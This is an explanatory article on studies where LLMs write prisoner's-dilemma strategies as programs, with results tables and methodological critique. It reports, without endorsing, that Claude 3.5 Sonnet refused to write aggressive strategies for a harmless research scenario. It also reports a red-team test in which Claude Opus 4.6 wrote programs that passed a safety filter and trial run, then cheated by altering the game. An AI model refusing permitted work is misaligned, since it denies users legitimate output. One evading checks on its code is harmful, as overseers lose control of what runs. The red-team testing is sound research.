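# How Willis et al. (2025) tested whether systems of LLM agents cooperate

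## The game, and why the models wrote strategies instead of choosing moves

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks for users and interact with other people's agents. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, has simple, exact models of such interactions. In the most famous, the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had.

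In January 2025, Richard Willis, Yali Du, Joel Leibo and Michael Luck, of King's College London, Google DeepMind and the University of Sussex, released *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, a study that used a repeated version of this game to test whether populations of LLM agents would move towards cooperation or conflict. They had two models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write complete strategies, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They then turned the strategies into Python programs, played the programs against each other, and simulated which kind takes over a population. Willis, Du and Leibo also presented a shorter abstract, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (2025), at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, with only the ChatGPT-4o results. Newer models have since replaced both models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest,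 but the method is still in use.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

In each round both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Willis and colleagues used the standard points, with the row player's score first in each cell:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

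If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more either way, so someone who plays once and cares only about points should defect. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

If the players will meet again, defecting now can lose a player points later. For example, an opponent might use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points per round, for an expected total of 3/(1−δ). Defecting from now on earns 5 points once and 1 per round after that, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). The first total is larger when δ is above 1/2, so with these payoffs even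 a selfish player should cooperate with grim trigger if another round is more likely than not.

(A last round that everyone knows about spoils the argument. Nothing follows it, so both players should defect in it. That makes the round before it the last one that matters, and the reasoning unravels all the way back to the start.)

Unlike grim trigger, tit for tat can return to cooperating after its opponent defects. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, and it appears throughout the literature on LLMs. In a match of 1,000 rounds, the length that Willis and colleagues chose, two copies of tit for tat earn 3,000 points each. A program that always defects scores 5 points against tit for tat in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999, for a total of 1,004, while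 tit for tat scores 999. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent within a match or finish more than 5 points behind. It does well in tournaments because it earns 3 points a round with every opponent that keeps cooperating.

### Asking a model for one move at a time

In most earlier studies, the model chose its moves one turn at a time. The experimenters described the payoffs in a prompt, asked for a move, added both players' moves to the prompt, and asked again.

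Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, ran a very simple version of this with five models. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the models answered with a single token (a word or a piece of one), choosing between options labelled F and J so that loaded words would not influence them. GPT-4 never cooperated again after a scripted opponent defected in the first round, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round. The players knew how many rounds there would be, so constant defection is the equilibrium and could be called good play. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again.

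Some other models looked more cooperative in *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), which had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and repeated each game 100 times. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than human players typically do, and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it almost always cooperated too.

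Fontana and colleagues also found a problem with the turn-by-turn design. The model's cooperation rate, which looks like a measure of niceness, depended partly on how much of the game's history the prompt included. Against an opponent that always defects, Llama 2 sensibly switched to defection within about ten rounds. But when the prompt included the full history, it drifted back toward cooperation, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. Showing it only the last ten rounds stopped the drift.

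More recent models behave differently again. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, and instructed each to maximise its own points. When they played a game only once, the newer models almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Repeating the games restored much of the cooperation. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. The grim trigger arithmetic predicts that selfish, competent players would score higher with repetition.

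### The case for programs

Willis and colleagues abandoned turn-by-turn play mainly because they thought LLMs were bad at it. They argued that models choosing one move at a time miss basic patterns, such as an opponent that mirrors their moves, probably because their training didn't include data in that form.

Their evidence, which is narrower than the complaint, came from *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against scripted opponents. Some opponents repeated one move, some cycled through two or three, and some copied the model's previous move or played the move that beats it. GPT-4 worked out the constant opponent in about three rounds and improved steadily against the cycles, but it had at best a slight edge against the opponents that copied or countered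 its moves. GPT-3 did little better than chance even when the opponent never changed its move.

So the finding about mirroring holds for models from 2023 in a different game, but it is less clear whether it still holds. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and a co-author (2026) had a small reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas. They probed after each sentence of its reasoning which type of opponent it had identified. Against tit for tat, its final answer was wrong in almost half the rounds. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looks identical to a program that always defects.

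A model of that size is weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested responded to repetition, and their written reasoning often referred to influencing the other player's later moves. That makes it unlikely that these models fail to notice when an opponent mirrors them. The complaint was reasonable about the models of its time, but it needs to be tested again before anyone applies it to current ones.

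In a follow-up with a partly different team, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still cite the rock-paper-scissors result. But they also make a more durable version of the argument, which is that a written strategy separates a model's strategic reasoning from its skill at reading a log of past moves. Llama 2's drift back to cooperation illustrates how the two can get mixed up. A program reads the log itself, and many of the programs in the 2025 study contain working code that detects simple repeating patterns up to a fixed length.

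A user can also read a program before running it, test it against chosen opponents, and reject it, which is impossible with moves a model has not made yet. Reading alone does not catch everything, at least when the reader is another LLM. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten straight rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. An error rate of 12% is high for a safety check, but a user can also test the program by running it, which is how the researchers determined the correct answers.

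Having models write strategies also requires fewer model calls, an advantage Willis and colleagues stress in the follow-up. The 2025 study has 75 strategies for each model and way of prompting. If every strategy plays every other once, there are 75 × 74 / 2 = 2,775 matches. At 1,000 rounds a match and two moves a round, one tournament contains 5.55 million moves, none of which needs a call to a language model. By comparison, the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, which use a model for every decision, contain a little over 50,000 decisions. In the follow-up, Willis and colleagues use this saving to run larger groups, with up to 256 players.

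### What a fixed program gives up

The programs cannot talk to each other. Most turn-by-turn studies of the prisoner's dilemma also forbid talk, but they could allow it, and some form of negotiation might matter a great deal. When Tewolde and colleagues let models propose and vote on contracts that move payments between players, the average payoff was 0.80 on their scale, compared with 0.59 for repeated play.

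A program also cannot be revised during a match. It takes the history of play as input, so it can react to anything the model that wrote it foresaw, as tit for tat does. If a situation arises that the code does not cover, the model cannot step in to change it. Willis and colleagues suggest that future work add both communication and revision during play.

A model that writes an aggressive strategy when told to might also play differently if it chose each move itself. Akata and colleagues saw a gap of this kind when GPT-4 played a game in which two players gain by picking the same option but prefer different ones. The scripted opponent alternated between the options. GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round five onwards but kept choosing the option it preferred. It started to alternate only when the researchers made it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own.

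The gap persists in newer models. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a game where six players pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining money with a known probability. On average, players keep more money by reaching the target only when that probability is above one half. When the researchers asked in separate calls, several models correctly judged whether reaching the target was the better option at different levels of risk, but their contributions in the game hardly changed with the risk. This may be partly due to the prompt, in which the group "must" reach the target and players have no stated goal of their own.

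Neither experiment compared a model's written program with its live play, so the size of the gap between them in the prisoner's dilemma is unknown. The gap matters less if a user will deploy a strategy that a model wrote, because the program is then the behaviour of interest and turn-by-turn play is the proxy. Willis and colleagues have such a case in mind, where agents share a computing service and act too fast for anyone to approve each decision, so people can only oversee the policy.

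### Programs that read each other's code

In the study by Willis and colleagues, people can read the programs, but each program receives only the moves, not the other programs' code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed this restriction in what they call an open-source game, where each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing any moves.

This changes what selfish players can achieve even in a single round. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both get 3 points. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Programs that can use only past moves cannot do this in a single round, because there are no past moves to react to.

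In the experiment, one model, Kimi K2, wrote the programs for both sides. It was told either to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped. The payoffs were the same 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each of ten cycles, the programs played ten rounds, then the model saw the opponent's latest program and the results and wrote a new program. This allows some of the rethinking that a fixed program rules out.

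The programs used the opponent's source code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also grew simpler, as the model settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of moves. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the programs grew more complicated. This evidence is thin, because it comes from one model and ten-round games, but it suggests that hiding the source code makes fairly little difference in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent's moves soon reveal most of the information a program needs.

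## How a prompt becomes a playable strategy

Willis and colleagues picked an attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and a style of prompt, then asked ChatGPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe in plain English a strategy that fitted the attitude. ChatGPT-4o then turned each description, including Claude's, into a Python function that takes the history of a match and returns a move. The researchers read the code to check that it was safe to run. They fixed bugs by hand if they could tell what the model had intended, and otherwise deleted the strategy and had the model write a new one.

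The researchers collected 25 strategies for each combination of two models, three prompt styles and three attitudes, for a total of 450 programs (2 × 3 × 3 × 25). They fixed this set before running any experiments and did not generate new strategies during play, because it is risky to run a language model's code without reading it first.

### Three ways of asking

The Default prompt describes the game and asks for a strategy with the chosen attitude. The Refine prompt begins the same way, then asks the model to list criticisms of its strategy and rewrite the strategy to address them. The model sees no match results, so its criticisms come only from rereading the strategy.

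With the Prose prompt, the model reads one of four stories with the same incentives as the prisoner's dilemma, such as a diplomatic negotiation over trade protocols, and writes a high-level strategy for that situation. It then sees a description of the game for the first time and converts its strategy to fit the game.

Willis and colleagues found that strategies from all three prompt styles drew on game theory, even when the prompt disguised the game. They concluded that LLM agents will apply game theory to real situations with a similar structure. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because every Prose strategy passed through a step in which the model was shown the game. The high-level strategies written before that step would be a better test, but the researchers do not analyse them separately.

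One of the original stories was about academic scientists who could share findings with a colleague or hide them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering and kept the situation otherwise similar. After that, refusals were no longer a problem. The change was sensible because the experiment needed 25 aggressive strategies, but it removed an effect relevant to the study's question. If a model sometimes refuses to write aggressive strategies, a population of its users will contain fewer of them, and the simulated populations don't reflect this because they contain only agents that complied.

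### What the programs look like

Cooperative and neutral strategies tended to cooperate in the first round and then broadly follow tit for tat. Aggressive ones typically opened with defection. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies also watched for a run of mutual defection and tried cooperating after it. The program below is an illustration, not one of the 450, and combines these behaviours:

```python
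def illustration(my_moves, their_moves):
    if not my_moves:
        return "D"                      # defect first
    run = ["D", "D", "D"]
    if my_moves[-3:] == run and their_moves[-3:] == run:
        return "C"                      # try to end mutual defection
    return their_moves[-1]              # otherwise copy the opponent
```

Against an opponent that always defects, this program cooperates in every fourth round. Against tit for tat, the two sides take turns defecting, so the program cooperates in half the rounds. When it plays a copy of itself, both sides defect for three rounds and cooperate from round four on. A program's cooperation rate therefore depends on its opponent.

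Claude's strategies, unlike ChatGPT-4o's, frequently compared their running score with the opponent's before choosing a move. With these payoffs, both players score the same in a round unless exactly one of them cooperates, in which case the defector scores 5 points more than the cooperator. The gap in scores is therefore always five times the difference in the number of times each player has cooperated. A program that starts defecting when it falls behind in effect checks whether its opponent has cooperated as often as it has over the whole match, while tit for tat considers only the opponent's last move.

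### Whether the attitudes show in play

To check that the programs behaved as requested, Willis and colleagues entered each model's 75 Default strategies in a tournament without noise (random errors in the moves). They counted how often strategies with each attitude cooperated with strategies with every other attitude.

| Model | Attitude | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
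| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| | Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| | Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Aggressive | 21% | 15% | 18% |
| | Cooperative | 16% | 99% | 98% |
| | Neutral | 17% | 99% | 99% |

ChatGPT-4o's aggressive programs cooperate in 26–30% of rounds and Claude's in 15–21%, while cooperative and neutral programs cooperate with each other in 98–100%. The example above, which cooperates with tit for tat half the time, is milder than the typical aggressive program.

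Claude's aggressive programs gain little advantage over its cooperative ones. When the two play each other, the aggressive side cooperates in 15% of rounds and the cooperative side in 16%. One side usually defects first and the other retaliates, after which their moves are similar.

Willis and colleagues found the most exploitation between ChatGPT-4o's aggressive and neutral programs, and reported a 12% gap in cooperation between them. But their table gives cooperation rates of 42% and 28%, a gap of 14 percentage points. The pairing's scores agree with the table. The aggressive side earned 2.26 points a round and the neutral side 1.55, and a fifth of that difference is 0.14.

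Willis et al. report this check only for the Default prompt, and Refine seems to have changed how the "aggressive" programs behave. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Refine programs averaged 2.20 points a round against each other. With these payoffs, they must have cooperated between 40% and 60% of the time, compared with 30% under Default.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the study with newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* and measured the same effect directly. The gap between the average cooperation rates of cooperative and aggressive programs was smaller under Refine than under Default for all four models: it fell from 56 points to 16 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 32 to 17 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 63 to 47 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 61 to 52 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparisons of aggressive programs across prompt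 styles therefore involve programs that are not equally aggressive.

The models also differ widely under the same prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs cooperate in under 3% of rounds against any opponent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperate in 63% of rounds against cooperative programs. Zúñiga Bolívar describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 as closely matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two tables show opposite patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive programs cooperated more with each other (21% of rounds) than with cooperative programs (15%), whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6's never cooperate with each other but cooperate with cooperative programs in 30% of rounds.

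### Why neutral looks like cooperative

Willis and colleagues offer two explanations for why neutral and cooperative programs behave almost identically. The models may have trouble telling the two attitudes apart in this game, or they may favour cooperation even when the prompt asks for neutrality. The researchers suspect that any such tendency comes from fine-tuning, the later stage of training that developers use to align models with human values. In their shorter conference abstract, they give only the second explanation.

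Cooperation rates cannot settle how the neutral programs differ from the cooperative ones. Without noise, any two programs that never defect first will cooperate in every round, whatever they would have done after a defection, so tit for tat, grim trigger and a program that always cooperates are indistinguishable when they play each other. Differences could only appear against aggressive opponents. There, ChatGPT-4o's neutral programs cooperated slightly more than its cooperative ones (42% against 37%), while one would expect the opposite if neutral programs fell between cooperative and aggressive ones.

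The word "neutral" may also give a model no real direction, so that it simply writes a strategy it expects to do well. The textbook answer for this game is something like tit for tat, so the model could write a cooperative strategy without being confused or having a preference for cooperation. This could be tested by asking for neutral strategies in games where the well-known good strategy is not cooperative.

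Zúñiga Bolívar's results show mostly the same resemblance in newer models, with neutral and cooperative programs almost identical for three of the four. The exception is GPT-5.4 Mini, whose neutral programs cooperate with each other in 88% of rounds.

### What the follow-up changed

In their 2026 follow-up, Willis and colleagues drop the neutral attitude and request only collective or selfish strategies. They also replace the prisoner's dilemma with three games for larger groups: a public goods game, where players pay into a fund that grows and is then split equally; a collective risk game, where everyone benefits only if enough players contribute; and a common pool game, where players harvest a stock that regrows. Several of their other changes address weaknesses in how the 2025 study produced its programs.

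Willis and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to code every strategy because they wanted to compare strategies, not coding skill. But if ChatGPT-4o misinterpreted a vague instruction in a Claude strategy or filled a gap with its own default, the result counted as Claude's behaviour.

In the follow-up, each model codes its own strategies. This is closer to real use, where an agent would probably write and run its own policy, but without a shared coder, differences between models may partly reflect how well they code. Zúñiga Bolívar, who made the same change, concedes this about differences between providers and suggests holding the coding model fixed. Having every model code every description would separate the effect of the strategy described from the effect of the coding, and with 75 descriptions per model and prompt style, it would take little compute.

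The effect of repairing programs by hand is harder to assess, because Willis and colleagues do not report how many of the 450 programs needed it. In the follow-up, automatic tests check the code instead of a person. If the code fails, the model rewrites it from the same description. Nobody corrects faulty logic in code that runs, so a model's mistakes still affect its results.

Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two older models in the first version of the follow-up, could not code some of their own descriptions. The researchers asked each for 600 strategies and kept the ones that worked, which probably favoured simple strategies. Deleting strategies with unclear bugs, as in 2025, would have the same effect. Code that passes the tests can also rest on a false assumption. Some of GPT-5 Mini's programs expected players to take turns cooperating and punished those who missed their turn, although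 the prompt had ruled out any such arrangement.

In the 2025 paper, each attitude was a single word without a definition, so a finding about aggressive strategies may partly reflect how a model interprets "aggressive". The current version of the follow-up uses four words for each attitude. The collective ones are "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial", and the selfish ones are "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish".

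For each word, the researchers compared the resulting programs with those from the other three words in its group and with those from the opposite group. Nearly every word produced programs closer to those of its own group. The exception was "collective" in the common pool game, where all three models wrote programs closer to the selfish ones. The first version of the follow-up used "collective" as its only word for that attitude and reported that the common pool game was the hardest to steer. The choice of word may have caused some of that difficulty. Nobody has run the same test on "aggressive", "cooperative" and "neutral".

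The follow-up also has 512 strategies per model and attitude for each game, while the 2025 study had 25 for each prompt style. If a model writes a certain kind of program one time in twenty, a set of 25 will contain none about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). Running more simulations with the same programs would not add the missing kind. Zúñiga Bolívar, who also used sets of 25, therefore limits the conclusions to those particular programs.

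The number of programs needed depends on how much they vary. In the first version of the follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative programs for the public goods game were nearly all alike, so a small sample would have represented them well, but its collective programs varied far more.

### Mapping behaviour over every history

To measure that variety, Willis and colleagues replaced the cooperation rate with a "behavioural fingerprint". In a small game with four players and seven rounds, they fed a program every possible history of its opponents' moves and recorded how often it cooperated after each one. A program sees only how many of its three opponents cooperated in each round, a number from 0 to 3. So there is one possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, 16 before the third, and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461. The fingerprint is the list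 of 5,461 cooperation rates, and the distance between two lists measures how differently two programs behave.

Fingerprints do not depend on which opponents are in the tournament, and they capture conditional rules that an average would hide. In the public goods game, the program nearest the average of Claude Haiku 4.5's selfish set starts by defecting for two rounds and defects again in the last. In between, it sometimes cooperates, but only if at least two opponents cooperated in the previous round. The corresponding program from the collective set starts by cooperating, and still cooperates a quarter of the time after a round in which no opponent did.

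The same method would suit the puzzle about neutral strategies. With a single opponent, a seven-round prisoner's dilemma has only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 histories. Tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation differ only after a defection, and most of these histories contain one. Seven rounds would still be too few to reveal a rule that responds only after, say, ten defections in a row.

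### Programs that the model rewrites after play

In both studies by Willis and colleagues, the model gets no feedback on how its strategy performed. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a program. Three times, Gallego ran ten copies of the program together, gave the model the results and asked for a better version. In the game Cleanup, players collect apples that grow only if someone gives up points to clean a river. Gemini's first programs earned the group an average of 0.45 points per time step. After three rewrites, the average rose to 1.79 when the feedback included only the average reward, and to 2.75 when it also included measures such as equality and sustainability.

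Gallego explains the difference by noting that having too few cleaners can produce the same average reward as having too many, and the extra measures distinguish the two cases. The size of that benefit is uncertain because each condition had three runs and the ranges overlap.

Feedback of this kind would greatly change the 2025 experiment. When every player runs the same code, no player can exploit another, and the conflict of interest disappears. The best program for a repeated prisoner's dilemma is then one that always cooperates, even though it would have no defense against an aggressive opponent. The rewriting experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner kept the conflict of interest because each side revised its program against a separate opponent.

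Rewriting programs during an experiment also makes it harder for people to read each one before it runs. Gallego relied on an automatic filter for dangerous commands and a 50-step trial run. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack this setup, the model wrote five programs that passed both checks and then cheated by altering the game, for instance by moving a player directly onto the apples. The attacks multiplied the cheating player's reward by up to 59.

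## What happened when the strategies played each other

Willis and colleagues ran a separate tournament for each model and prompt style. Every pair of the 75 programs played a match of 1,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated each tournament 20 times. The repeats matter only for noisy matches and for programs that choose some moves at random, because otherwise two programs play exactly the same match every time.

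A single move can change the scores for a whole match. Two copies of tit for tat cooperate throughout and earn 3 points each per round. If one opens with defection instead, it earns 5 points in the first round and the other earns 0. Each then repeats the other's last move, so they swap roles every round until the match ends, and each averages 2.5 points a round. If both open with defection, they defect forever and earn 1 point each per round.

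### Payoffs without noise

Each cell below holds the average points per round that an attitude earned against aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents, in that order.

| Model | Prompt | Aggressive earns | Cooperative earns | Neutral earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | Default | 1.81 / 2.09 / 2.26 | 1.55 / 3.00 / 2.99 | 1.55 / 2.99 / 2.99 |
| | Refine | 2.20 / 2.57 / 2.63 | 2.53 / 2.99 / 2.99 | 2.55 / 2.97 / 2.97 |
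| | Prose | 1.65 / 2.29 / 2.35 | 2.08 / 2.82 / 2.89 | 2.12 / 2.89 / 2.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 1.56 / 1.42 / 1.44 | 1.41 / 2.99 / 2.98 | 1.47 / 2.98 / 2.98 |
| | Refine | 1.87 / 2.18 / 2.04 | 2.10 / 2.86 / 2.67 | 2.01 / 2.69 / 2.50 |
| | Prose | 1.64 / 2.24 / 2.19 | 2.02 / 2.64 / 2.65 | 2.00 / 2.64 / 2.63 |

(The paper gives the possible range of these averages as 1 to 5. The lower limit is really 0, which a program that always cooperates earns against one that always defects.)

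The best response to an opponent is the attitude that earns the most against it. Against ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Default programs, aggression earns 1.81 and the other two attitudes earn 1.55, so aggression is the best response to itself. A user who expects aggressive opponents should therefore be aggressive too. Against cooperative or neutral opponents, aggression is the worst choice by a wide margin.

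One attitude dominates another if it earns more against every kind of opponent. Under Refine and Prose, both cooperation and neutrality dominate aggression, so a user has no reason to choose aggression, whatever others do. Claude's programs follow the same pattern, though under Default, aggression earns only slightly more than neutrality against aggressive opponents (1.56 versus 1.47).

The Default result did not hold for the newer models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. Against aggressive opponents, all four models' cooperative Default programs earned at least slightly more than their aggressive ones. The difference was large for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 1.89 compared with 1.00. Under the other two prompts, aggressive programs did better against aggressive opponents in three cases: Gemini 2.5 Flash under Prose and Refine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro under Prose. So the prompt alone does not reliably determine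 whether aggression is the best response to aggression.

### Outscoring an opponent without earning much

In the 2025 results, aggression was usually the worse choice, even though the aggressive side outscored its cooperative or neutral opponent in every pairing but one. The exception was Claude's Default programs, where neutral beat aggressive by 1.47 to 1.44.

The gap between two players' average payoffs is always five times the gap between their cooperation rates, a special case of a formula in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014). This determines the difference between their payoffs but not how much either player earns. When ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Refine programs play its cooperative ones, the aggressive programs earn 2.57 points a round and the cooperative ones earn 2.53. The lead of 0.04 means that the aggressive programs cooperate less often, by just under one percentage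 point. A cooperative program in their place would have earned 2.99 points a round, which is 0.42 more than they did.

A tournament from 1996 contains an extreme version of this. Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu, in *Our Meeting With Gradual*, entered 12 classic strategies with the same payoffs and match length. No opponent outscored the program that always defects, but it finished tenth. Tit for tat outscored nobody and finished second. (The winner was the researchers' own invention, gradual, which answers an opponent's *n*th defection with *n* defections and then cooperates twice to make peace.)

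Game theorists call a strategy a rival if no opponent can outscore it, and a partner if it aims for mutual cooperation. Tit for tat can be both only when players never make mistakes, according to *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020).

### Whether refinement makes aggression more dangerous

Refine raised the scores of aggressive programs. Those written by ChatGPT-4o scored 2.20 against each other, up from 1.81 under Default, and 2.57 against cooperative programs, up from 2.09. Willis and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because a smaller gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs makes aggression more viable.

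They also explain that the scores rose because the aggressive programs cooperated more, which weakens the warning considerably. The cooperative opponents' scores rose from 1.55 to 2.53, about twice the aggressive programs' gain. Under Default, the aggressive programs cooperated 11 percentage points less than their cooperative opponents. Under Refine, the difference was less than one point, so almost no exploitation remained.

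The warning partly holds under Refine, because users have less reason to avoid aggression. Against a cooperative opponent, a user who chooses aggression over cooperation earns 0.91 fewer points a round under Default but only 0.42 fewer under Refine. However, aggression is no longer the best response to itself under Refine, since cooperative programs earn 2.53 against aggressive ones, while aggressive programs earn 2.20 against each other.

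Willis et al. also conclude that refinement did not significantly affect the cooperative and neutral strategies. This is true of ChatGPT-4o but not of Claude, whose neutral programs earned 2.98 against each other under Default and 2.50 under Refine.

Zúñiga Bolívar measures the gap with an index: the average aggressive payoff across the three kinds of opponent, divided by the average cooperative payoff. Refine raised it for all four newer models, for example from 0.61 to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same calculation for the 2025 data gives a rise from 0.82 to 0.87 for ChatGPT-4o and from 0.60 to 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the index goes up both when aggressive programs get better at exploiting others and when they become less aggressive. The score gap within a match helps to distinguish the two.

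For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the index rose mostly because the programs became milder. Aggressive programs' scores against cooperative ones rose from 1.89 to 2.82, and the cooperative programs' scores rose almost as much, from 1.89 to 2.77.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results fit the warning much better than any in the original study. Its aggressive and cooperative Default programs earned 1.24 each against each other. Under Refine, the aggressive programs earned 2.29 and the cooperative ones 1.47. That gap of 0.82 means that the aggressive programs cooperated 16 percentage points less than their opponents. The largest gap in the 2025 matches without noise was 0.71, for ChatGPT-4o's aggressive Default programs against neutral ones. Refinement can therefore make exploitation more effective, but it did not do so with ChatGPT-4o.

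### The test against human-written algorithms

To check whether a model's programs do well only against other programs from the same model, Willis and colleagues repeated the 1996 tournament with three extra simulated players, one for each attitude. Each of these "attitude-agents" draws a random program from its attitude's set of 25 before each match. The researchers ran the tournament 200 times for each model. They count 11 human-written algorithms, but the original paper and the *Tournaments* page for Axelrod-Python, the software library they used, both list 12.

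With Default programs, the cooperative and neutral agents did well for both models and the aggressive agents did poorly. The attitude-agents' scores varied more between runs than those of many human-written algorithms, partly because each agent's programs differed widely in quality. The aggressive agent did much better when the researchers repeated the test with ChatGPT-4o's Refine programs.

Willis and colleagues take the Default result as a sign that the models are better at writing cooperative strategies, although they acknowledge that aggressive ones might do better against other opponents. The choice of opponents probably matters a lot. The 1996 field included a strategy called mistrust, which plays tit for tat but defects on the first move. It scored 25,921 points, compared with 31,411 for ordinary tit for tat. Much of the gap came from its match with grim trigger, which defects forever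 once its opponent defects. Mistrust earned 1,003 points in that match instead of 3,000.

Most of the models' aggressive programs also open with defection, which would greatly lower the score of even an otherwise excellent program against these opponents. The test shows that aggression does badly against opponents that retaliate, but not whether the models wrote aggressive strategies badly. A fairer test would add human-written aggressive strategies and compare their scores with those of the models' versions.

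### What noise does to the payoffs

The last set of matches added noise, which is the probability that a strategy's chosen action is swapped for the other one (Knight, 2021, *Axelrod Documentation*). Willis and colleagues set it at 10% for each player, so at least one move is swapped in 19% of rounds. This is high compared with the 1% and 5% that *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) used in large tournaments with the same library.

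Noise changes the range in which most scores fall. If both players always intend to cooperate, both moves come out as intended in 81% of rounds, exactly one is swapped in 18%, and both are swapped in 1%. Each player then averages 0.81 × 3 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89 points, which is as good as 3 was without noise. If both always intend to defect, the average is 0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.29.

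The cells again hold the payoffs against aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents.

| Model | Prompt | Aggressive earns | Cooperative earns | Neutral earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | Default | 1.52 / 2.17 / 2.15 | 1.69 / 2.62 / 2.57 | 1.68 / 2.60 / 2.55 |
| | Refine | 2.18 / 2.47 / 2.47 | 2.37 / 2.61 / 2.60 | 2.36 / 2.61 / 2.59 |
| | Prose | 1.93 / 2.53 / 2.45 | 2.09 / 2.74 / 2.67 | 2.08 / 2.71 / 2.65 |
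| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 1.51 / 1.45 / 1.58 | 1.53 / 2.07 / 2.06 | 1.54 / 2.00 / 2.31 |
| | Refine | 1.95 / 2.02 / 2.11 | 1.98 / 2.05 / 2.14 | 2.01 / 2.14 / 2.24 |
| | Prose | 2.19 / 2.42 / 2.35 | 2.19 / 2.51 / 2.46 | 2.22 / 2.53 / 2.48 |

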